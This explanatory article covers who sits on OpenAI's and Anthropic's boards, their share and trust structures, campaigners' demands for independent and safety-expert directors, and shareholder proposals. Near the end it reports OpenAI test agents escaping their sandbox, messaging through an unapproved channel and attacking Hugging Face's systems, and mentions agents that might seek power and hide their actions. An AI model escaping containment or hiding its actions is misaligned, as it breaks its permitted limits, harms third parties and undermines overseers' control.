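# Who should sit on AI companies' boards: demands for safety expertise, independence, CEO exclusion and public seats

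## What does an AI company's board do, and who chooses its members?

A board of directors is the group of people who oversee a company and can hire and dismiss its chief executive. Since November 2023, campaigners, researchers, former directors and public officials have asked for changes to who sits on the boards of the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. Most of these demands concern two developers in San Francisco: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and was founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021. The leaders of both have said publicly that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. Both companies also have unusual legal structures, which their founders meant as a check on the pursuit of profit and which depend on the votes of a small number of people.

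In November 2023, four of OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he had his job back within five days. Three of the four directors gave up their seats. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out, and much of the later argument about board seats stems from that week.

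### What directors decide

Both companies come under the corporate law of Delaware, the US state where most large American companies register. Delaware law gives the board final authority over the business, but directors meet only a handful of times a year and leave daily management to executives. The board itself decides who the chief executive is and what that person earns, whether to issue new shares, and whether to merge with or buy another company. At an AI developer, the board may also have to judge how much risk is acceptable before the company releases a new model, but only if somebody brings the question to it.

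Directors decide by majority vote. A single director can ask for documents, question managers and put a dissent on record, but cannot give orders. An AI safety expert on a seven-member board has one vote and can try to persuade the other six directors.

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). Directors of an ordinary Delaware company work mainly for its shareholders, but directors of a PBC must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and against a public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it first sells shares to the public, gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The law leaves directors to decide how much weight to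 give each of these interests, so two boards with the same purpose could run the same company quite differently.

Boards delegate some of their work to committees, which are smaller groups of directors with one task, such as checking the accounts or finding new directors. A committee has as much authority as the full board gives it. Some committees only advise, but OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can delay or halt the release of a model. Some boards also admit observers, who can attend meetings and may learn as much as directors do, but cannot vote.

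### Why the right to appoint counts for more than a title

Whoever can appoint and remove directors has more power than the board's chair. The chair runs meetings and has considerable say over the agenda, but has one vote, like every other director. A person or body that can appoint and remove a majority of the directors can replace them, and the new directors can replace the chief executive. This right often influences directors and executives even when nobody uses it, because they know it exists.

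The right to appoint a director is separate from the right to remove one, and removal matters at least as much. Someone who can appoint a director but not remove them has to wait for the term to end if the choice turns out badly. Even both rights together give only limited control, because a director owes a legal duty to the company and cannot simply take orders from whoever appointed them. The appointing body can choose people whose judgement it trusts and replace them if it loses that trust, but it cannot cast their votes for them.

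For any board seat, it helps to ask who chose the member, who could remove them, and who chose the people with those powers. The answers are rather different at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI has one board for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and another for OpenAI Group PBC, the company that runs the business. This arrangement dates from October 2025, when OpenAI completed a recapitalisation (a change in who owns what) after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed its plans for about a year. The Foundation controls the Group through its right to appoint and remove the Group's directors. This control does not depend on the Foundation's stake in the Group, which was about a quarter of the equity when the recapitalisation closed.

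Only the Foundation's sitting directors vote on who joins its board. A nonprofit of this type has no shareholders.

Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board, and Bret Taylor, a software executive, chairs both. In July 2026, OpenAI added the heads of two banks, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Two directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, vote only on the Foundation's board. Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the SSC. Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board and the SSC more recently, led OpenAI's research from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. The Foundation also made him a non-voting observer on the Group's board.

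The overlap gives the nonprofit's directors firsthand knowledge of the business, but it also makes the Foundation's right to remove Group directors awkward to use. Most of the people voting on a removal would be Group directors themselves, judging decisions they had shared in.

### Anthropic's seven seats

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board. It has up to five trustees, who do not sit on the board themselves. Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of its management and investors, and they hold no Anthropic shares. They also advise the company's leaders on major decisions, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026).

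*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), posted on the online forum LessWrong on 7 October 2026, about six weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, described the board's seven seats using the company's charter. It reported that holders of common shares elected two directors, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with voting preferred shares elected one, Yasmin Razavi. The Trust held the other four seats and had filled three, with Reed Hastings, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Liddell's election by the Trust is inferred by elimination, because Anthropic did not say at his appointment who had elected him.

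The Trust's fourth seat was empty because Jay Kreps had resigned from it in May. That left six directors, three from the Trust and three others, so the board could split evenly. loops found that under the charter at the time, the chief executive would break such a tie, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. Until the seat was filled, the Trust could therefore lose a vote even if all its directors voted together, despite being entitled to a majority of the seats. The trustees could have elected someone to the empty seat at any time.

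They do not seem to have done so before the shares went on sale. Anthropic's *Announcements* list no new director between 28 October and 10 November 2026, and no successor to Kreps was publicly known by early December.

The trustees, like the directors of the OpenAI Foundation, choose their own colleagues. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports, from the final prospectus (the finished version of the sale document), that a majority of the sitting trustees appoints each new one after notifying the Nominating and Governance Committee of Anthropic's board, and that terms last a year and can be renewed without limit. The trust agreement was not public in October, and loops pointed out that it might contain further rules on how trustees are chosen. The charter required Anthropic to notify the Trust before taking certain steps, including transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone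 else, presumably so that the Trust could act through its directors before the step was final.

### What the share sale changed

Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, and the share sale closed the next day. Anthropic (2026) reported gross proceeds of about $93.5 billion, plus another $26 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies. The company now has five classes of stock, and the differences between them determine which shareholders elect which directors.

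The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Anthropic's large business partners hold Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits but no vote except where the law requires one. By Zinner's reading of the prospectus, Amazon has 14.6 percent of the company's stock and Google 13.4 percent, but their Class N shares give them no say in electing directors. They have other rights under their contracts to supply computing power and financing.

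The Trust holds the only Class T share, which lets its trustees elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. The share gives the trustees a vote on little else and earns the Trust no money. This majority predates the sale. The Trust had held the right to four seats since February 2026, under the charter Anthropic had as a private company, though Zinner notes that one of the four has an additional approval requirement.

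The founders' Class F share is new. It too is a single share, held by a company whose only initial members are Anthropic's seven co-founders. According to Anthropic, it carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of every director outside Class T. The founders would therefore win such a vote even if every other voting shareholder opposed them. Anthropic warned in its filing that buyers of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

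*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the rules for the Class F share. Issuing new stock cannot dilute it. If most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes split the same way as the Class A votes, which in effect lets the other shareholders decide. The share lapses once fewer than three of the seven co-founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The founders' voting power does not depend on how much stock they own. Each held about 240 million Class A shares at the time of the filing, or roughly a tenth of the company for all seven together. Giving away 80 percent of their stakes, as each has pledged to do, would not reduce their 50.1 percent of the vote.

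Before the sale, the preferred investors had their own board seat. Now the general vote elects all three directors whom the Trust does not, and the founders hold a majority of that vote. Their majority also makes Anthropic a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some requirements on independent directors. Zinner found the same 50.1 percent and the same four-to-three division of seats in the final prospectus as in the S-1.

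Employees other than the co-founders are to receive Class E stock, which has no economic value and can vote only on certain limited matters. One of those matters concerns the Trust, which the founders and employees can together overrule, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. According to loops, under the charter in force before the sale, shareholders could not convert the Trust's stock into ordinary shares without the Trust's consent.

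### Who holds the seats

Anthropic's directors are listed below as of 7 October 2026, and its trustees as of later that month, when Kahn reported the newest appointment. The OpenAI directors who joined by early 2025 were all on the board at the recapitalisation of October 2025, but some may have left since.

| Body | Member | Route to the seat |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic board | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Common shareholders elected him; the founders' Class F share now decides the seat |
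| Anthropic board | Daniela Amodei, president and chair of the board | Same as Dario Amodei |
| Anthropic board | Yasmin Razavi, investor at Spark Capital | Preferred shareholders elected her; the Class F share now decides the seat |
| Anthropic board | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | The Trust elected him |
| Anthropic board | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis | The Trust elected him |
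| Anthropic board | Chris Liddell, former finance chief of Microsoft | The Trust elected him (by inference) |
| Anthropic board | Vacant; Jay Kreps left in May 2026 | The Trust has the right to fill it |
| The Trust | Neil Buddy Shah (chair), head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Anthropic's board chose him as one of the first trustees, in 2023 |
| The Trust | Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security | The trustees appointed him in 2025 |
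| The Trust | Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve | The trustees appointed him in July 2026 |
| The Trust | Christopher Stubbs, Harvard astrophysicist | Joined in October 2026; sitting trustees choose new ones |
| The Trust | Vacant; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left in August 2026 for a job at Anthropic | The trustees have the right to fill it |
| Both OpenAI boards | Bret Taylor (chair) | Joined in the settlement that brought Altman back, November 2023 |
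| Both OpenAI boards | Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora | The one director who stayed on after November 2023 |
| Both OpenAI boards | Sam Altman, chief executive | The directors restored his seat in March 2024 |
| Both OpenAI boards | Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, former Sony executive | Sitting directors added them in March 2024 |
| Both OpenAI boards | Paul Nakasone, retired general | Sitting directors added him in June 2024 |
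| Both OpenAI boards | Adebayo Ogunlesi, investor | Sitting directors added him in January 2025 |
| Both OpenAI boards | David Vélez and Robin Vince, heads of banks | OpenAI appointed them in July 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation board | Zico Kolter, chair of the SSC | Sitting directors added him in August 2024 |
| OpenAI Foundation board | Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | The Foundation appointed him after the recapitalisation |

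Hardly anyone in the right-hand column was chosen by someone outside the company's own circle. The Trust comes closest to being an exception, but Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and trustees have chosen the rest.

### Other developers

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have nothing like the Foundation or the Trust. Google DeepMind is part of Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, has a conventional board. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a little over half of the votes that elect it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, holds most of the votes at Meta. xAI, which makes the Grok models, has belonged to the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026, and SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, holds most of its votes. Founders have this kind of control at companies outside AI too. In 2025, 41 percent of companies going public in the United States had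 more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures that Lichtenberg takes from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Anyone who wants a different director at one of these three AI developers has to persuade the founders or a legislature. Partly for that reason, most proposals about board seats focus on OpenAI and Anthropic, where a body with a public purpose already has the right to fill them.

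### The four demands

The proposals contain four demands, and many combine several of them. The first is for directors with safety expertise, who know enough about the dangers of AI systems to judge the evidence managers give them. The second is for independent directors, who have no ties to the managers and investors whose decisions they review. The third is to keep the chief executive off the body that oversees safety, or at least out of choosing its members. The fourth is for public seats, for directors who represent the public, whether a government names them or the public chooses them in some other way.

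## Who has asked for changes to these boards, and what exactly did they ask?

Most written demands for changes to an AI company's board concern OpenAI, and most of those went to Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI began as a charity, and attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, so Bonta and Jennings could press OpenAI for changes it would not have made by itself. No charity controls Anthropic, which probably explains why so few of the demands mention it. Other demands have come from shareholders of Alphabet and Amazon, who can put proposals to a vote, and from experts who answered a survey.

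### Why the choice of directors should matter

A researcher who thinks a new model is dangerous can publish a warning, and a public official may be able to sue, but neither can simply hold back a release scheduled for next week. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can hold one back, and a board can dismiss a chief executive who ignores its concerns. Directors have wide discretion over when to use these powers, so it matters a good deal who they are. A director who cannot follow the technical evidence will probably defer to the managers presenting it, and one with a stake in the business may lose money by voting for a delay.

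Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to Attorneys General Bonta and Jennings, asked them to ensure that OpenAI's board had "the necessary independence, resources, information, and will to push back against management". Independence and will are qualities of the directors, but the company has to provide the resources and information. A safety expert on the board without staff or access to internal test results may know little more than an outsider.

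In a follow-up letter in May 2025, Not for Private Gain pointed out that the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance profit against its public purpose, whoever appoints them. If OpenAI's nonprofit fired directors for putting profit first, their replacements would have the same legal duty in the same circumstances, and might have to make the same choice. The campaigners therefore asked for the company's charter to require directors to put OpenAI's mission above every other interest. They also asked for the nonprofit to have the power to fire the company's directors and executives or, failing that, for an independent system for enforcing the duty, at least as strong as the attorneys general's existing oversight.

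### What experts agreed to in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) is the earliest of these texts and predates the crisis at OpenAI. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks) should do. Fifty-one replied, about half of whom worked at AI developers. Each respondent rated up to 50 statements, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

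One survey statement was that every such company should have a permanent board committee to oversee how it manages risk. Of the 37 people who answered, 30 agreed (81.1 percent), two strongly disagreed, four did not know, and one was neutral. That was slightly below the survey's average agreement of 85.2 percent. Respondents agreed with nearly every statement, and 98 percent backed measures such as assessing a model's risks before releasing it. Schuett and colleagues suspected that the statements' abstract wording had made agreement easy. They noted that, as far as public information showed, none of the leading developers had a board risk committee at the time.

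The survey is much weaker evidence about who should sit on such a committee, because none of its statements covered directors' knowledge or independence. The closest one called for rigorous background checks on directors, senior executives and key employees, and 31 of 38 respondents agreed with it. When Schuett and colleagues asked what was missing from their list, one respondent proposed an independent board with technical AI safety expertise and a mandate to put society's benefit above profit. Many campaigners now want something close to this, but the other respondents never rated the proposal.

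The EU's July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice takes a similar approach. It gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to make a specific body responsible for overseeing the gravest risks. This can be a risk or audit committee of the board, or another suitable independent body. The code lets the company choose the body's members.

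### Letters to the attorneys general

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring under which its nonprofit would have lost control of the business and become a separate philanthropy with a large shareholding. Not for Private Gain responded to that plan with a letter dated 17 April 2025. The signatories included ten former OpenAI employees, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and several professors of corporate law. They mainly asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in charge.

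The letter ends with its requests about the board, some much more precise than others. The signatories asked that a majority of directors have "no direct or indirect personal interests" in OpenAI's for-profit business, which an official with access to the directors' finances could check more or less by counting. They also asked for the removal of any director "found to have undermined the integrity of the board's decision" on the restructuring, but did not name anyone or specify who would make the finding. They wanted a board with the expertise to tell when the business was acting against the mission, but did not mention AI safety or any other field, so OpenAI could have argued that its existing directors already qualified. The remaining requests were for staff and a budget suited to a company with thousands of employees, for prompt answers from managers, and for the attorneys general or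 an independent body to make sure the changes happened.

OpenAI changed course on 5 May 2025, announcing that the nonprofit would stay in control. In October it completed a revised restructuring on terms agreed with the attorneys general. In Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), published that November, four of the campaigners called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. They welcomed a new rule that most of the Group's directors must be independent, but worried that the Group's board would itself decide who counted as independent. They also pointed out that the Foundation no longer had the sole power to remove Group directors. Shareholders can also do so by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.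 Investors could use this power to remove a director they consider too devoted to the mission.

The November statement is more specific about appointments than the April letter. It lists five signs by which the public could judge OpenAI over the following year. One is the appointment of a new, independent director with relevant expertise to the Foundation's board. The campaigners reasoned that the Foundation, once responsible for managing the whole business, now mainly reviewed safety and security decisions, and that its current directors had not been selected for that work. Another sign is a chief executive for the Foundation who is independent of the company and knows enough to oversee its safety decisions. The campaigners wrote that Altman, as the company's presumptive chief executive, should be ineligible for that post.

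They also wanted directors who sat on both boards to keep track of which board they were acting for, and to address the problem if they could not. The other two signs were full-time staff and outside experts for the Safety and Security Committee, and more public disclosure. Not for Private Gain called it unrealistic to expect part-time directors to oversee a company of OpenAI's size and pace by themselves.

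OpenAI appears to have since met at least one of these demands by appointing the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board. The campaigners were not solely responsible, because the attorneys general had already required the Foundation to have a second director who did not also sit on the Group's board.

### Complaints about overlapping boards

A separate group of Californian charities, unions and civic organisations first raised concerns about OpenAI's assets and later about its board. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent in January, a coalition of foundations and nonprofits argued to California Attorney General Rob Bonta that OpenAI's plan endangered assets it held in trust for the public. In April more than 50 organisations petitioned him to halt the conversion until the funds were back under nonprofit control,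 according to the Economic Security Project's *Over 50 Organizations Call on CA AG Rob Bonta* (2025).

By June, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition was urging Bonta to investigate how the nonprofit was run. Nonprofit Quarterly described the worry that if the nonprofit's directors overlap too much with the company's leaders, it becomes hard to tell whose interests they serve. Orson Aguilar, a coalition member who heads the advocacy group LatinoProsperity, later told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he found it difficult to see how essentially one board could follow a charitable mission at the restructured OpenAI while maximising a company's profits. Critics of OpenAI contrast it with Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls a large drug company but has a fully independent board.

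The coalition wrote to Bonta again in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. It asked him to evaluate whether the Foundation's governance protected against conflicts of interest and provided independent oversight of the charity's assets (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). The coalition cited text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives, which it said raised the question of whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board. It did not propose a maximum overlap between the boards or a list of ties that should disqualify a director. In another letter that year, it asked Bonta to look into OpenAI executives' ties to Cerebras, a chip company that had signed a large contract with OpenAI (Russell, *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*).

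In July 2026 the coalition appealed to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) explained in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that they wanted the SEC to pause OpenAI's planned share sale, or attach conditions to it, until the company had fully disclosed the risks in its governance. One such risk to investors is that the Foundation, which must put its mission ahead of the share price, controls the company's board. This argument is slightly awkward for a coalition that wants the Foundation to have real control, but the coalition can consistently want that and also think investors should know about it. Aguilar and Bracy also reported that Bonta's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI.

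Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, argued in a letter to the attorneys general that the for-profit business already controlled the nonprofit and its board. Public Citizen thought the nonprofit could not be expected to act independently in future. On that view, adding one or two independent directors to the existing board would achieve very little.

The OpenAI Files, a collection of evidence from more than 200 sources published in June 2025, often come up in the same discussion. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which co-published them, listed among the findings directors with "significant potential conflicts of interest" who were overseeing the decision to restructure. Its summary of the recommendations calls for "robust oversight mechanisms" but no specific change to the board's membership. Fortune (2025) described the Files as an effort to expose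 problems and propose a better way of running the company. They are probably most useful to the debate about seats as evidence for others. Not for Private Gain cited them in November 2025 when it questioned whether certain directors were really independent.

### Shareholder proposals

Shareholders of an American listed company can put proposals to a vote at its annual meeting. These votes are usually advisory, so the board can ignore a proposal even if it wins a majority, though directors may lose votes at the next board election for doing so.

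In 2024 the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, asked Amazon's board to create a committee of independent directors on AI and human rights. The union's examples of risks included discrimination by AI systems that help make personnel decisions. Under the proposal, as recorded by PRI, a network for responsible investors, the committee could have met employees, customers and suppliers and hired its own experts. Shareholders rejected it on 22 May (Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Investors Rebuff Studying AI's Impact on Human Rights* (2024)). In 2025 the AFL-CIO made a milder proposal, asking for an outside assessment of whether Amazon's board and committees were set up to oversee the same risks. ICCR, a coalition of investors with many religious members, included this proposal in its list for that year's meeting. It received 10.27 percent of the vote, according to PRI's *Human Rights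 Impact of AI Deployment at AMAZON.COM, INC*.

At Alphabet's meeting on 5 June 2026, the pension plan of the United Church of Canada proposed adding AI oversight to the charter of the board's audit committee. The proposal won 3.73 percent of the vote. Alphabet's directors replied that the board already had technical depth and had set up a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, reports that this committee met once during the year. It also credits the proposal with prompting the company to act before the vote, but the order of events alone cannot establish that.

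Alphabet's founders could defeat any proposal they opposed, so the official result doesn't show much about what other shareholders thought. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates their support by assuming that all shares in the founders' class, which carry ten votes each, backed the board. On that assumption, the AI committee proposal got about 11.5 percent of the remaining votes. A proposal to give every share one vote, which got 31.1 percent of all votes, got about 96 percent of the remaining ones. Outside shareholders apparently want much more say over who runs Alphabet, but most of them do not want to tell the board which committee should handle AI.

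*A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, suggests an explanation. It found that investors were reluctant to override a board unless somebody had identified a clear problem and a sensible remedy. Investors may also have thought that audit committees already had too much to do. Another 2026 proposal, for a worker-oriented AI advisory council at Amazon, received 0.001 percent support by the firm's figures. Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026. Meta's shareholders also voted in 2026 on a proposal for equal voting rights, which would have done more than any of the AI proposals to change who could choose directors. It won 26.5 percent overall, and Glass Lewis calculated that most shareholders outside the founder's control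 supported it.

Companies can also keep proposals off the ballot more easily than before. They used to ask the SEC's staff whether it would object to excluding a proposal, and sometimes it did. The staff largely withdrew from this role for the 2026 season, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). Four of the twelve proposals Amazon tried to exclude in 2025 still reached a vote, compared with none of the seven it tried to exclude in 2026.

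### Which demands are common and which are rare

Independence is the most common demand. Nearly every letter about OpenAI raises it, usually as a complaint about conflicts of interest, and the proposal for a new committee at Amazon specified independent directors. Requests for a committee or other named body responsible for AI are also fairly common. Requests for safety expertise are rare. Lawyers, charities and investors wrote most of these texts, and their fields have established tests for independence, while safety expertise has no agreed definition. Only one text would bar a chief executive from a particular post, and none would give the public a voting seat.

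| Kind of demand | Who asked, and for what | Precision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee or other named body for AI risk | Most respondents to Schuett and colleagues; the AFL-CIO at Amazon; a church pension plan at Alphabet | Clear about the body, vague or silent about its members' knowledge | OpenAI has a safety committee and Alphabet a risk committee; shareholders rejected both proposals |
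| Independent directors | Not for Private Gain: a majority with no personal interest in the business | High | The attorneys general required an independent majority on the Group's board, which judges independence itself |
| Independent oversight in general | EyesOnOpenAI, in its letters to Bonta | Low: a request for a review | Bonta's office has an open investigation into OpenAI; the two boards still largely overlap |
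| Safety expertise | Not for Private Gain: a new Foundation director with relevant expertise; one survey respondent | Moderate: the field is clear, the standard is not | The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano |
| CEO exclusion | Not for Private Gain: no role for Altman as the Foundation's chief executive | High: a named person and a named post | The attorneys general's terms keep Altman off three committees of the Group's board, a different restriction |
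| Removal of directors | Not for Private Gain: any director who undermined the decision on restructuring | Low: no names and no judge | Directors who had joined by early 2025 still had their seats that October |
| Public seats | No direct request; the advisory council at Amazon comes closest | Not applicable | Almost no support |

The attorneys general had legal power over OpenAI, and demands that reached them sometimes became binding terms. Shareholders wrote equally specific proposals for Amazon and Alphabet but had no ally with comparable legal power. How specific a demand was therefore does not seem to have decided whether it succeeded.

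### Do board seats distract from regulation?

Two former OpenAI directors have raised some of the strongest doubts about this approach. Tasha McCauley joined the board in 2018 and Helen Toner in 2021, both hoping that OpenAI's structure could become a model for responsible AI development. Both were among the four directors who dismissed Altman. Six months later, in *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments had to regulate. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, also treated the turmoil at OpenAI as a sign of self-regulation's limits. This experience is hard for campaigners to dismiss because the 2023 board had much of what they now ask for. It had independent directors who worried about safety and had the legal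 power to fire the chief executive.

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and his co-author Idan Reiter go further and argue that such directors can damage their own cause. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, summarises their paper, whose main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 they decided not to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Unilever overrode them the next year and gave the licensee permanent rights. Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors tried to remove Altman, but he is still there and they and many safety researchers have left.

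He prefers directors whom investors can remove if enough of them agree, because the threat of removal would keep the directors from going too far. Many campaigners would see that threat as the problem, because the people who could remove a director lose money when a release is late. There is little evidence for either view. Fried and Reiter found only three companies that had ever given such directors power over investors, and one of them, Anthropic, had not yet faced a serious test. We also can't know how safe OpenAI would be today if its directors had not fired Altman.

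The case for regulation can also support the campaign for board seats. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, complained in *Should Big Tech Determine if AI Is Safe?* (2024) that nobody in the US government could stop a company from releasing an unsafe model. It wanted officials to have that power. Until they do, a company's own board may be the only body that can block a release. Jason Green-Lowe of the same group signed the Not for Private Gain letter a year later, so at least one advocate of regulation evidently saw no conflict between regulation and the campaign for board seats.

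Board reform and government oversight are hard to separate at OpenAI. State attorneys general wrote the requirement for an independent majority into an agreement with the company, and Not for Private Gain thinks they could intervene if the Foundation's directors failed to stop a dangerous release for commercial reasons. But the attorneys general had this influence only because OpenAI started as a charity. They have no comparable power over Meta or Alphabet, where Toner and McCauley's argument for legislation is much harder to rebut.

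## What counts as safety expertise, and does an expert on the board help?

In 2025, the coalition Not for Private Gain asked OpenAI for a director with relevant expertise. Not For Private Gain (2026) made the request again, asking that both this director and the nonprofit's future chief executive have expertise in safety and security as well as philanthropy. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 text includes a test for deciding whether a candidate qualifies. People use "safety expertise" in at least three senses, and a company can satisfy one without satisfying the others.

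### Three definitions

On the narrow definition, a safety expert is someone who has done research on alignment or on loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The argument for this strict definition is that the danger is new and few people have studied it. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the overall risk at about 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. He reasoned that developers train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done, and that AI systems may soon speed up AI research. Someone who had spent a career on aircraft or chemical plants would probably struggle to tell whether a developer had this problem under control, as would many good machine-learning engineers.

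A middle definition includes people who study how AI systems break or how attackers get into them, such as researchers in robustness (whether a system still behaves properly when it receives unusual or hostile inputs) and security. The broad definition covers anyone who has overseen risk in a hazardous industry such as aviation or nuclear power. These people may know little about language models, but they have seen how small failures lead to accidents when nobody follows them up, and how people soften bad news before it reaches the board.

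The kind of expertise a board needs depends partly on what its directors have to decide. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, that "we're not just talking about existential concerns here". He listed stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), help designing bioweapons, and chatbots' effects on people's mental health. A committee of only alignment researchers would be poorly prepared for much of that list.

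Each of the three kinds of knowledge could have been useful in an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel nobody had approved, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. As early as May, an OpenAI team noticed agents on separate tasks writing to each other but did not understand what it meant, as an alignment researcher might have. A security specialist would have worried about the hundreds of stored credentials that the agents could read. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company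 patched it and resumed the tests three days later. An air accident investigator would see these events as a string of near misses.

All of this is much easier to see in hindsight. It is also unclear whether any of these warning signs reached the SSC before the attack. If none did, an expert on the SSC could not have interpreted them.

### How many experts sit on OpenAI's safety committee?

OpenAI last published a full list of the SSC's members in September 2024, when *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. O'Brien still counted four members in November 2025. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, so the committee has five members if nobody has left.

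There is some indirect evidence that nobody has left the committee. *Our structure*, a page on OpenAI's website, listed eight Foundation directors, including all four members of the committee, before three more joined in 2026. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published about a year after the restructuring, counted eleven directors, so all eight had apparently kept their seats. OpenAI could have changed the committee without announcing it, but the five names are the best available list.

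Christiano easily meets the narrow definition. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests. He also contributed to early research on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He meets the middle definition too, because he has evaluated advanced models for the US government, including their abilities that matter for national security. Whether that work counts as overseeing risk in a hazardous industry depends on whether AI is a hazardous industry.

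Kolter is a harder case. In announcing his appointment, OpenAI (2024) described his work as mostly about "AI safety, alignment, and the robustness of machine learning classifiers", but the achievements it listed are mainly about robustness. He developed early methods for building models with a mathematical proof that small changes to the input cannot alter the result. In 2023 his team automated the search for text that makes a language model bypass its safeguards. This research prepared him very well to judge whether safeguards are effective, but it mostly concerns people misusing a model. The narrow definition is about models that act against people's intentions, so he meets it only on a generous reading.

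Nakasone led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, the military's cyber warfare organisation. He has no record of alignment research. He qualifies under the middle definition if ordinary computer security is enough, and under the broad one because he has managed large, dangerous operations. D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer site Quora and used to be Facebook's chief technology officer. Seligman is a lawyer who was general counsel of Sony. Both may well be good directors, but neither meets any of the three definitions.

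| SSC member | Narrow: alignment or loss-of-control research | Middle: machine-learning robustness or security | Broad: risk oversight in a hazardous industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| Zico Kolter | Arguable | Yes | No |
| Paul Nakasone | No | Arguable | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | No | No | No |
| Nicole Seligman | No | No | No |
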